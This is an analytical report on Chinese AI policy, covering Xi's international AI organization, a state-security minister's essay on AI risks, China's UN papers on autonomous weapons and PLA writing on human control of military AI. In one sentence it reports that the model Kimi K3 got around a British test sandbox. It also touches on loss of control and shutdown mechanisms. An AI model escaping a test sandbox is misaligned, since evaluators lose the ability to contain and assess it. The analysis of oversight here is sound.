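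Membership is open to all countries. PTS (2026), Taiwan's public broadcaster, reported that 29 had signed at a conference attended by official delegates from more than 100 countries and international organizations. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, six regional centres for AI applications, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. In September, according to a Bloomberg report carried by InternetUA, he proposed an open-source AI community to the BRICS group of emerging economies and invited its members to join the new organization.

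These offers could affect safety indirectly, because countries that build their services on Chinese models may also adopt Chinese standards. TC260 has named the organization as a place to align rules. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees the organization as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. Schaefer thinks that China's earlier attempts to found technology organizations had little success, but that this offer is more attractive because many countries cannot afford the best American models. Schaefer was waiting for a broader range of members before judging it a success.

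Xi said AI should not erode the uniqueness of countries' cultures, and the CAC published an initiative on agents at the conference with a section on respecting different models of governance. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina questions this promise of diversity. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the language model that Taiwan is building on its own government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters.

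### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI governance in the CAC's magazine. His ministry handles foreign intelligence, counterintelligence and the protection of the Party's rule. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, the essay begins with eight points drawn from Xi's statements on AI, so it is also a minister's interpretation of what Xi wants. One point is that innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement".

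Chen lists six kinds of risk, in this order:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which threatens China's political system and ideology.
2. AI makes it cheaper and easier to find software flaws and attack critical infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies use AI to collect data, and Chinese users leak data by giving it to foreign AI products.
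4. Some countries use export controls, technical standards and closed models to monopolize the technology.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility, and the law lags behind.
6. AI is changing warfare, and the side with better algorithms gains the initiative.

None of the six risks is an AI system escaping human control. The fifth comes closest, since a decision that nobody can explain is hard to correct. In the other five, the main danger comes from a human adversary. Chen also mentions the agents that Chinese users nicknamed "lobsters", but the danger he describes in the Chinese text is that an outsider could use them to take over the user's device.

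Political security comes first partly because AI is so widely used. Chen writes that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, and that these products were processing over 140 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) every day. He calls the resulting danger "cognitive warfare" (认知战), meaning an enemy's attempts to change what a population believes. *Anquan* here means the security of the Party's rule, and controlling AI means controlling what people can use it to spread.

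Chen's third and fourth risks are also somewhat at odds with Xi's objection to overstretching national security. Chen accuses other countries of abusing the concept of national security to restrict technology, but in the same essay he treats the use of foreign chatbots and open-source agents as a concern of the security services.

According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen wants closer coordination between government departments, stronger security reviews and a platform for supervising AI security. He also wants more research on chips and basic software, and faster progress on laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight. A law on research and development could close the exemption for models that companies use only internally, and would then serve technical safety as well as political security, whatever Chen's reasons for proposing it.

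The essay shows that political control was still a priority for a very senior official two months after Xi's speech. It is weaker evidence of the priorities of the leadership as a whole, because we would expect a state security minister to begin with subversion and spies. Version 3.0 of the Framework, which TC260 published the next day, does cover loss of control. Both documents came from the CAC's side of the bureaucracy.

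### The guidelines of 9 October 2026

In October, the Central Committee and the State Council returned to the older wording of safe, reliable and controllable AI in their guidelines on new quality productive forces. The wording appears at the end of a paragraph on "AI Plus", the programme for spreading AI through the economy, after sentences promoting AI phones, connected cars, humanoid robots and test sites for industry. The paragraph does not mention human control or loss of control, and its only safety measures are the three systems that Xi named in April 2025.

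Under a later point on market supervision in the full text from Xinhua, officials are to strengthen governance in "AI, biology and other fields", and regulators in general are to make fewer on-site inspections. Fewer inspections might suit most industries, but a regulator may have to visit a company to check how it secures an unreleased model.

The leadership showed more concern about wasted money. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) reports that officials whose blind investment causes major losses will be held accountable. An official of the planning agency, explaining the guidelines, listed safety as one of four parts of the work on AI, alongside technical breakthroughs, the supply of resources and large-scale use. The official also told local governments to treat the guidelines as a major political task and to correct the rush into identical projects.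 The sentence on safety in the AI paragraph sets no penalty comparable to the one for blind investment. Provincial leaders therefore have a more obvious reason to avoid funding robot factories that fail than to set up emergency response systems for AI.

### Three interpretations of Xi's position

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Lu writes in DigiChina's forum that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of a speech or mention it briefly alongside other topics, but Xi made it the second of his four recommendations. He had also given it more attention at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu thinks the leaders saw the safety of foundation models, the large models that other products run on, as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind, and came to see it as their own problem as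 those models approached the frontier.

The timing supports this explanation, since Moonshot released Kimi K3, which later got around a British test sandbox, to coincide with the conference. However, placement is weak evidence. Xi put innovation before risk, gave risk a single paragraph, and listed measures that were mostly the same as those of April 2025.

Arcesati accepts that the reference to loss of control is new, but doubts that it shows a concern with alignment as foreign AI safety researchers understand it. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal used a wider idea of human control, which Arcesati takes to include preserving human judgment, agency and power in a society full of AI. On this view, people could lose control even if AI systems followed their instructions. For example, doctors who approve every recommendation from a diagnostic program have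 handed over their judgment, even if the program works as its developer intended.

This interpretation fits Xi's first question, about getting along with machines that think, and the guidelines on agents, which reserve certain decisions for the user. It fits the phrase "inherent risks" less well. Arcesati acknowledges this and reads the phrase as a possible sign that Xi worries about design flaws in models and about unpredictable behaviour.

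A third explanation is that the leadership wants to improve China's standing abroad. Xi was speaking to foreign leaders and launching an organization that needed members. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state had called for international red lines on AI. Lu argues that China gains credibility, including in markets where it hopes to sell AI, by showing that it shares such concerns. Lu combines the first and third explanations and leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". In April 2025, Xi had similarly called AI a public good for all humanity, a phrase that Singer traced to a 2024 statement by scientists at an AI safety meeting in Venice.

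Diplomacy may explain why Xi used the term "loss of control" in public in July and why the leadership left it out of a domestic economic document in October. But it cannot be the only reason officials discuss the risk, because Xi had already raised it with the Politburo in January, and TC260 wrote its more detailed passages mainly for Chinese companies.

### Evidence that would separate the interpretations

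Rules for models that the public never sees would be the best sign of concern about how AI systems behave, because such models cannot spread political rumours among the public and regulating them would do little to impress foreign governments. The State Council asked for better testing and certification at its June 2026 meeting, and Schaefer expects more testing of capabilities before release. Tests of whether an agent stops on command would support Lu's account, but a longer list of forbidden political answers would not.

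Arcesati suggests watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or only to tighter regulation of the industry. Public funding for research on detecting deception, or on keeping a shutdown mechanism working, would be hard to explain as censorship. A lack of such funding would be harder to interpret, because companies and the Shanghai AI Laboratory might do the research without a new programme.

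If China limits its open-weight models, the form of the limits would also help show its motive. If it restricted any model that could help with a serious cyberattack, at home as well as abroad, the motive would probably be safety. Restricting only foreign access would suggest that Beijing fears losing technology to competitors, a possibility Arcesati also raises. In July Xi still encouraged open source, and Schaefer concluded that Xi was not ready to give up the influence that popular Chinese models bring.

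The wider idea of human control would be reflected in rules about people's work. Regulators might forbid courts from relying on an AI's draft judgments, or require doctors to reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Such rules would apply even to a system with a perfect safety record, so concern about misbehaving models could not explain them.

If China's main aim is standing abroad, its leaders are likely to talk about human control mostly to foreign audiences, and the new organization is likely to spend its money on training and infrastructure. The organization's first announced offers fit that pattern. The evidence would point the other way if China set up a programme to test frontier models and published the results even when a Chinese model failed, or if it offered to let foreign experts check Chinese safety measures, whether through the organization or in the talks with Washington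 that followed Xi's visit in September 2026.

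## China's papers to the United Nations on military AI

China has set out its position on military AI mainly in papers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so any party can block a new rule. Much of their discussion since 2016 has concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The papers show which limits China is willing to propose for every country, including itself, but they are not orders to the PLA.

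### The 2016 and 2018 papers

The *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) contains China's harshest assessment of autonomous weapons. The delegation doubted that such weapons could distinguish soldiers from civilians, and thought they could not judge proportionality, which means weighing expected harm to civilians against military gain. It also predicted that they would lower the cost of war and so make wars more frequent.

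China therefore supported a legally binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, similar to the CCW's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. That 1995 protocol bans using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it doesn't ban developing them, and it doesn't cover rangefinders and other lasers that may blind someone by accident. China argued that national reviews of new weapons could not replace a protocol on autonomous weapons, because the reviews differ from country to country and are not binding. It asked governments to use the weapons cautiously, especially near civilians, until they agreed on a solution.

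By April 2018 China's written position had softened. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found that a new Chinese paper for the CCW's expert group left out the call for a protocol. Instead, China asked only for "full consideration" of how general legal norms apply, and warned against any prejudged outcome that might impede the development of AI. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation nevertheless announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on using "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". An online essay, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, says China continued to support a binding instrument through 2018, which matches the delegation's announcement but not the paper it had just submitted.

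The delegation stressed that the ban would cover only the use of the weapons. A country could still develop, build and stockpile them, and its rivals would have reason to do the same in case the ban failed in wartime. China has accepted broader bans on other weapons. For example, it is a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits development, production and stockpiling. On the day of the Geneva announcement, China's air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Holding a contest is far from deploying a weapon, but Kania concluded that the commitment was unlikely to stop China from building autonomous weapons.

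### What China asked of governments from 2021 to 2025

China submitted its first paper on military AI in general to the CCW's review conference in December 2021. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) urges countries, "especially major countries", not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It also asks them to obey international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), hold humans ultimately responsible, train operators, restrict the military use of data and avoid fielding risky technology too early.

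The ministry also asked for better "security, reliability and manageability" and for greater capacity for "assessment, management and control". These phrases look like different English translations of the 2017 plan's three adjectives and its goal of assessment and *guankong*. The paper ends with an objection to "overstretching the notion of national security", a complaint about technology restrictions that Xi repeated in Shanghai in 2026.

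China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), written for an expert session that July, is the most specific of the series. It divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which countries would prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate.

In November 2022 China gave the CCW another paper, on the ethics of AI. According to Xinhua (2022), China asked governments to prepare for worst-case scenarios, set up early warning, protect personal data, and ban uses of AI that violate laws or ethical standards. It also called for an international agreement on AI ethics. China submitted the paper to a conference on weapons, but Xinhua's report does not mention weapons or human control over them. The requests it describes are about civilian AI, and a government could meet most of them without changing anything in its armed forces.

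Two more texts appeared on 27 November 2025. One was a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). In its section on military AI, the office applied the slogan to the armed forces, calling for "safe, reliable and controllable military applications of AI", which the 2017 plan had not done in its passage on defence. The office also promised that China would not enter an AI arms race, and called for quality control, a mechanism for responding to risks, and education in military ethics. In the same paragraph, it wrote that China "advances its military intelligence", almost certainly meaning that China is building AI into its armed forces (the PLA's "intelligentization"), not spying.

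The other text was a short CCW paper, mostly about landmines and the general state of the treaty. In it, China (2025) called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons and asked for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. Both texts from that day mention China's 2021 position paper, but neither repeats the 2022 classes or the proposal for a ban. China had not withdrawn the proposal but was no longer promoting it prominently.

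### How the papers word human control

| Text | Wording on human control |
|---|---|
| CCW paper, December 2016 | The human role "requires a strict definition"; "meaningful human control" is too vague |
| CCW paper, April 2018 | Human-machine interaction helps prevent killing "caused by breakaway from human control" |
| Position paper, December 2021 | Weapons "must be under human control"; countries should make efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time" |
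| CCW working paper, July 2022 | Acceptable weapons are "always under human control" and people can suspend them "at any time" |
| Ethics paper, November 2022 | None in Xinhua's report; the Chinese ambassador asked for "safe, reliable, controllable" AI |
| White paper, November 2025 | Weapons are "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" |
| CCW working paper, November 2025 | None |

In 2016 China rejected the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners and many governments favour, as too imprecise. It has since adopted "human control" instead, but has not given the strict definition it once demanded. The closest it has come is to require that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time.

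In 2021 China asked countries only to make efforts towards that requirement. In 2022 it made the requirement a condition for calling a weapon acceptable. The 2025 white paper omits it and says instead that control should prevent "unauthorized actions". An action could be unauthorized because a drone exceeded its orders or because an officer launched it without orders. In the white paper's passage on nuclear weapons, China promises to prevent any "unauthorized or accidental launch" and says its units follow the orders of the Central Military Commission exactly. If officials had that passage in mind when they wrote about military AI, they may have meant control over soldiers as much as over machines.

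None of these phrases requires a person to approve each attack. In *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, expects China to interpret "human control" as "human-on-the-loop" supervision, in which a person watches and can step in. The stricter alternative is "human-in-the-loop" approval, in which the weapon waits for a person's decision. Takshashila thinks the looser interpretation would leave substantial room for autonomous swarms and automated targeting. The 2022 paper supports this expectation because it allows an acceptable weapon to have "a high degree of autonomy" and calls for people to be able to suspend it, but not for them to approve its attacks in advance.

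### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

Under the 2022 paper, an unacceptable autonomous weapon has these features:

- Lethality: it carries a payload sufficient to kill.
- Autonomy: there is no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- No termination: once it has started, nobody can end the operation.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
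- Evolution: it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what humans expected.

In April 2018, China had listed the same five characteristics as a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, but in 2022 it used them to identify only the worst ones.

How much China would prohibit depends on whether a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. China introduced the list by saying that the features of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to the following", which most naturally means that such a weapon has every feature listed and perhaps others. The next paragraph is clearer, because there China proposed a legal instrument, again modelled on the blinding laser protocol, to prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics". The proposed ban would therefore cover only weapons with all five features, and adding a sixth would narrow it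 further.

China considers a weapon acceptable only if it is always under human control. People must be able to use it in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way and suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the law of armed conflict.

China asked countries to "prohibit the unacceptable parts and regulate the acceptable parts", but many weapons would fall into neither class, and China did not provide for them. For example, the ban would not apply to a missile that circles over an area, attacks only radar transmitters and cannot be called back, because it is not indiscriminate and does not learn. The missile would not be acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. An anti-personnel mine, if counted as autonomous, would have every feature of an unacceptable weapon except evolution.

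China's proposed rules for acceptable weapons are loose. China asked for risk reduction, training, self-restraint in research, and human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, but left each country to decide on specific measures according to its "own national situation". In 2016, China had argued that national weapon reviews were inadequate because they vary between countries and bind no one. Both objections also apply to national measures for acceptable weapons.

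The paper is also inconsistent about which uses of autonomy raise humanitarian concern. China wrote that autonomy raises none when it is outside the "killing chain", the steps that lead to an attack, and gave reconnaissance drones as an example, but two paragraphs later it included observation in the chain. Software that finds targets for a gun crew could therefore be inside or outside the chain. Armies were already using AI for that task, as the 2025 white paper acknowledged by mentioning "AI-assisted systems" in recent conflicts.

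### A drone swarm that can be recalled

In a hypothetical attack, an army launches fifty drones with explosive charges to search a valley for tanks. The drones divide up the area, choose their own targets and attack without human approval. Their software recognizes tanks reliably and does not change after launch. An operator watches from a distance and can recall all the drones by radio, but the enemy may jam the radio during the attack.

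| Feature | Radio works | Enemy jams the radio |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Present | Present |
| Autonomy | Disputed: nobody approves targets, but the operator can recall the drones | Present after the jamming starts |
| No termination | Absent | Present, unless the drones are built to abort |
| Indiscriminate killing | Absent | Absent |
| Evolution | Absent | Absent |
| **Class if all features are required** | Outside the ban; acceptable if recall counts as control | Outside the ban, but no longer acceptable |
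| **Class if lethality plus one other feature is enough** | Unacceptable, unless recall counts as control | Unacceptable |

If the proposed ban covers only weapons with all of the features, as its text indicates, it would not cover the swarm even if the operator had no radio, because the swarm can tell tanks from tractors and does not learn. With a working radio, the swarm would probably count as acceptable, and the army's own government would write the rules for it.

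Even if a weapon need not have all the listed features to be unacceptable, lethality cannot be enough by itself, because acceptable weapons are lethal too. If lethality and any one other feature were enough, the swarm's classification would depend on whether being able to recall it counts as "human intervention and control". The swarm would be unacceptable if control means choosing the targets, but acceptable if it means being able to stop the attack. Jamming that prevented recall would make it unacceptable even under the second definition, unless its designers had programmed it to return or self-destruct on losing contact.

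A working recall button can also be useless if a drone dives on its target within seconds of recognizing it, because an operator watching fifty video feeds may not notice a mistake in time. China did not specify how much time or information the operator needs. It encouraged more specific criteria for judging autonomy and evolution but did not ask for any on suspension, even though its category of acceptable weapons depends on whether humans can suspend them.

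### The criticism that the ban covers almost nothing

Kania criticized the five features in 2018 because they would exclude a weapon with even limited human involvement and the ability to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, as well as any weapon with a failsafe for shutting it down after a malfunction. She argued that a ban this narrow might be symbolic and could implicitly legitimize the weapons it left out. For comparison, she cited the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms, which defines an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. A weapon that fits the PLA's definition would not be indiscriminate, so the proposed ban would not cover it.

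The ban would cover a weapon few commanders would want, because a machine that kills regardless of its target could attack the army that launched it. The law of armed conflict already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so China would give up very little. The ban would be narrow, as the blinding laser protocol was, but it might still have some value as a precedent, since states would have agreed for the first time that some autonomous weapons are intolerable.

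The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) made a similar complaint about the 2021 position paper, calling it "gibberish" that placed no restriction on machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. The article is right about choosing targets, but it overlooks the paper's sentence on human control and suspension, which would at least exclude a weapon nobody can stop. It also cites the analyst Megha Pardhi, who thought China wanted to look responsible and might have favoured regulation because it feared falling behind.

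In its papers, China defended the narrow approach without naming these critics. In 2016 the delegation called definition and scope "the precondition and basis" for any other discussion, and in 2022 China again described the definition as the key to practical measures. Much of the relevant technology also has civilian uses, and China argued that a broader discussion would raise more concerns and make agreement less likely. It added that the CCW exists to restrict certain weapons, not to prohibit all of them.

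China also defended its position on grounds of military need. It wrote that autonomy helps weapons survive and adapt on a complex battlefield, and that a weapon may be autonomous at one stage of an attack without being indiscriminate. It concluded that general prohibitions could weaken countries' "legitimate defense capabilities", and asked negotiators to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people. The argument is reasonable for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could. It is weaker against limits on weapons that target people, and China proposed no separate rule for those weapons.

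Asking for definitions first is practical, since states cannot obey a ban unless they know what it covers. But in a forum that works by consensus, a country can also delay a treaty for years by withholding agreement on the definition. In 2022 China stated that sorting weapons into two classes would not hamper further discussion of the definition, but it did not offer to agree on a ban before settling the definition. The case for waiting became much weaker on 5 September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the agreement as a step towards talks on a possible treaty.

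### Summits on military AI and votes at the UN

Governments have also discussed military AI outside the UN, at summits on "Responsible AI in the Military Domain". At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, China declined to endorse a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". The blueprint included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a principle that Xi accepted two months later in a statement with President Joe Biden. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

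None of these documents was legally binding, so neither signing in 2023 nor refusing later changed what China was legally free to do. The 2025 white paper offers a possible reason for the refusals. It rejects "discriminatory and exclusive rules" made by groups of countries and calls for the UN to play the central role, with every country taking part. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the call to action China signed in The Hague also came from outside the UN. China may have found general principles easier to accept than a detailed list of measures.

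China has not always supported proposals within the UN either. In November 2023 it abstained when the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. Such resolutions still have broad support, with 163 states in favour in October 2026, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a report by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The General Assembly can pass a resolution over the objections of the major military powers, but it cannot bind them. Decisions in the CCW require those powers' agreement, which gives China a strong practical reason to call the CCW the most appropriate forum.

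By the summer of 2026, the wider effort to set global rules on military AI appeared stuck. In July, Yang (2026) reported in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that the head of the UN's disarmament research institute had called for a pragmatic dialogue on AI in warfare.

### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

The CCW's parties held their next review conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. China was not among the sponsors. The parties agreed only to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, in the words of the conference president, Julien Thoni, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Thoni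 said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", without naming them.

The parties did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The report mentions no such accusation against China. The decision needed consensus and China chose not to block it, but accepting a compromise is a much weaker sign of support than proposing one.

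Thoni expected the coming work to separate weapons that humanitarian law forbids from those that states may keep but should regulate. China proposed a similar division in 2022, but other governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross have also proposed two-part schemes, so the resemblance is poor evidence of Chinese influence. The Red Cross would draw the line very differently. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people, which would make a swarm that targeted soldiers illegal even if its operators could recall it.

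A binding treaty would be compatible with what China has written since 2016 if it banned only a small class of weapons. If China insists on all five features, the tank-hunting swarm will be among the weapons that each state regulates for itself. Other governments would then have to persuade China to accept common rules for these weapons, such as a minimum time for an operator to intervene or a requirement that drones abort when they lose contact.

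## What the Chinese military writes about AI and commanders

PLA officers and military academics, writing for one another, discuss human control over weapons mostly as a question of who makes better and faster decisions in battle, while China's papers to the United Nations treat it as a matter of law and ethics. According to *Command Confrontation* (Kania 2025), the military debate grew rapidly in 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat leading human players at the game of Go. That year the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department called for using AI in a new joint command system. PLA wargaming specialists recognized that a real battlefield is far more complex and uncertain than a game.

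### What PLA writers expect AI to do in command

Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's ground forces, surveyed the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the PLA Daily published in 2023 and found that 132 discussed military AI (*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025). Decision-making was the most common use, in 40 articles. Unmanned weapons came next with 27, ahead of operations to influence what people think (14) and battlefield awareness (10).

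The writers wanted AI to begin by sorting data from satellites, drones, radars and undersea sensors, which collect more than any staff can read. AI could combine this data into one picture of the enemy, the weather and the terrain. It would then help draft plans, simulate them, estimate their chances of success and suggest changes to the riskiest parts. During the battle, it would track each unit and propose new deployments. Most of these writers valued speed above all, because a commander who decides sooner can seize the initiative.

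Some Chinese military writers expected AI's role to grow in three phases. At first, an officer planning an operation would ask a language model about similar wars in history. Later, the model would use the commander's guidance to write reconnaissance and firing plans, and eventually the whole operational plan. In the last phase, AI would run operations from planning through combat and dominate battlefield decisions.

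As evidence that the last phase would come, writers pointed out that AI had outscored 90 percent of candidates on the American bar exam and that AlphaZero had beaten AlphaGo after learning only from games against itself. These results are weak evidence about war, because exam questions have agreed answers and a Go program can play millions of games under fixed rules, whereas an army fights few wars and its enemy can change the rules. Other writers in the same newspaper doubted that computers could learn at the pace of a battle without quantum computing.

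PLA researchers have since turned to more practical designs. Kania describes proposals for command systems that use several AI agents. Kania also describes War Skull, a decision-support system from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology that reportedly moved from wargames towards operational use. In July 2026 a writer in the PLA Daily was still calling for a leap in "intelligentized" command and control for more complex and intense battles. The following month, a Bloomberg report carried by InternetUA described an article in *China Military Science* by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wanted algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time.

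Doubts about its own commanders also give the PLA a reason to want help with command. Since 2015 its leaders have complained of "five incapables" (五个不会) among some commanders, who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Kania notes that official writing still describes the problem as not fully solved, despite a decade of harder training. AI could help with most of these tasks. But an officer who cannot judge a situation is also unlikely to notice when an AI system's assessment of it is wrong, which makes human supervision less reliable.

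### In, on and out of the loop

PLA writers describe the human role in the same terms as Western writers. A person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop supervises and can step in, and when people are out of the loop, the system acts alone.

In a 2019 PLA Daily article, Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, proposed dividing authority by the level of the decision. Iida summarizes their proposal in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a 2022 survey of the debate.

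| Level | Typical decisions | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | Choosing targets and permitting attacks, for example in air, missile and network defence | AI, except where the operation is politically sensitive, has special objectives or takes place in a complex environment |
| Campaign | Planning operations, assigning duties, allocating resources | Humans, who could transfer part of this authority to AI |
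| Strategy | When to start and end combat, command of personnel, weapons that could cause mass casualties | Humans, with AI in a supporting role |

Yuan and colleagues wrote that humans must keep final decision-making authority however fast AI improves. But they wanted machines to take command at the tactical level, where weapons are fired, because they considered human reactions too slow. A human could therefore hold final authority over a war in which software selects and attacks individual targets. Their exceptions to machine command might restore much of the human role, since almost any clash between Chinese and American forces would be politically sensitive.

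Iida found no consensus on how much decision-making to leave to machines. Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University thought that neural networks might eventually make strategic decisions with no human involvement. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces argued that machines cannot match human creativity and flexibility and that people will remain the decisive factor. Writers also had not settled on a term for decisions that people and machines make together.

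On 31 December 2024, a PLA Daily article set out a simpler formula, "humans plan and AI executes", according to *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a South China Morning Post report in The Star. Commanders would devise the strategy and tactics, and AI would carry them out under some human oversight. The article also recommended that machines analyse data and suggest actions while "final decisions rest with human commanders".

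If AI only suggests, a person decides whether to attack after the software has made its suggestion, but if AI executes a human plan, the person may have finished deciding before the software finds a target. An officer could order a drone swarm to clear a valley, leave every attack to the drones, and still be following the slogan. The article leans towards closer human control, and says that even advanced systems such as autonomous missile defence typically leave the final decision to human operators. Yuan and colleagues had listed missile defence among the tasks where AI should take command.

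PLA writers most often defend the commander's role by arguing that a machine cannot be held responsible for its decisions. A 2025 article argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. This argument does not depend on people making better decisions than machines, so it would still apply if AI improved. It does not settle how closely the commander must supervise, because an army can hold a colonel responsible for launching a drone swarm whether or not the colonel approved each target.

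*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) asks whether an army can give artificial general intelligence the authority to fire intelligent weapons. Refusing would take away much of the weapons' power to deter, the paper argues, while agreeing would entrust human lives to machines with no connection to them. The paper does not choose between the two, but it concludes that AI "must remain subject to human control" because people may misuse it in moments of passion and because its training always leaves some bias.

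Both authors work at the National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They also asked whether people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves. This question is much closer to what TC260 later described as loss of control than most PLA writing on command is. Their translator, who published the English text on the forum LessWrong, found no follow-up in later PLA writing, which turned to practical matters such as using the Chinese model DeepSeek.

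Kania judges that the PLA has been more pragmatic than the American and other NATO militaries. Chinese officers looked for whichever combination of people and machines would win, and were less inclined to treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement. If she is right, the PLA is most likely to preserve the commander's role where people still outperform machines, and least likely to do so in fast work such as air defence.

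### Lim's count of PLA Daily articles

Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, conducted the largest study of what the newspaper PLA Daily publishes about AI and commanders. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Lim collected more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026, selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control, and searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords. Lim counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a person, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

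| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Linking AI to command | Lim gives only the growth | | Roughly 3 times |
| Asserting the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Share of AI articles that assert it | 4.7% | 6.1% | |

Lim emphasizes that articles asserting the commander's authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, but about two-thirds of that increase reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. Had these articles remained the same share of its AI coverage as in 2018, the newspaper would have published about 117 of them in 2025. Their share of the articles that link AI to command grew by only about an eighth, and the true change could be close to zero, because the growth in articles linking AI to command is given only as "roughly tripled".

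The counts are therefore better evidence that the reassurance about commanders persisted than that it grew more insistent. Enthusiasm for AI rose steeply over these years, and the reassurance kept pace, though editors could have let it fade.

The method cannot show how much authority the writers wanted commanders to keep. The 2019 proposal by Yuan and colleagues would probably count as affirming human authority, even though it gave AI the decision to fire. A keyword search could also pick up an article that mentions "human-in-the-loop" only as one option among several. Lim acknowledges that the numbers measure how often the newspaper frames the issue in certain ways and are not a close reading of every article.

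Lim also compared the reasons writers gave and found that arguments about the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command outnumbered those about Party control by well over 20 to one. Lim cautions that the two overlap in the PLA. An officer who defends commanders on professional grounds may also be protecting the officer corps from political interference.

### Why PLA writers distrust military AI

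A commander with the final say still depends on the information and options that the machine presents. The best survey of Chinese doubts about those machines is *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study of 130 Chinese journal articles published from 2020 to 2022, just before chatbots became popular. It concentrates on the 59 articles that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and civilian academics wrote 12. The remaining 11 had other authors or gave no affiliation.

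Many of these experts worried that nobody can see why a neural network gives a particular answer. A commander who receives a recommendation without reasons has little basis for accepting or rejecting it. Some feared that soldiers would distrust such systems and not use them, while others feared that soldiers would rely on them too much. The experts considered opaque systems especially risky in nuclear command and early warning, where a false alarm could start a war.

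Data was a more specifically Chinese problem, because the PLA has not fought a war in over four decades and has little combat data for training AI. Exercises are smaller and less intense than real battles. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy added that some military records exist only on paper, so other units cannot use them. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label correctly, because the people recording it might not know what they had seen.

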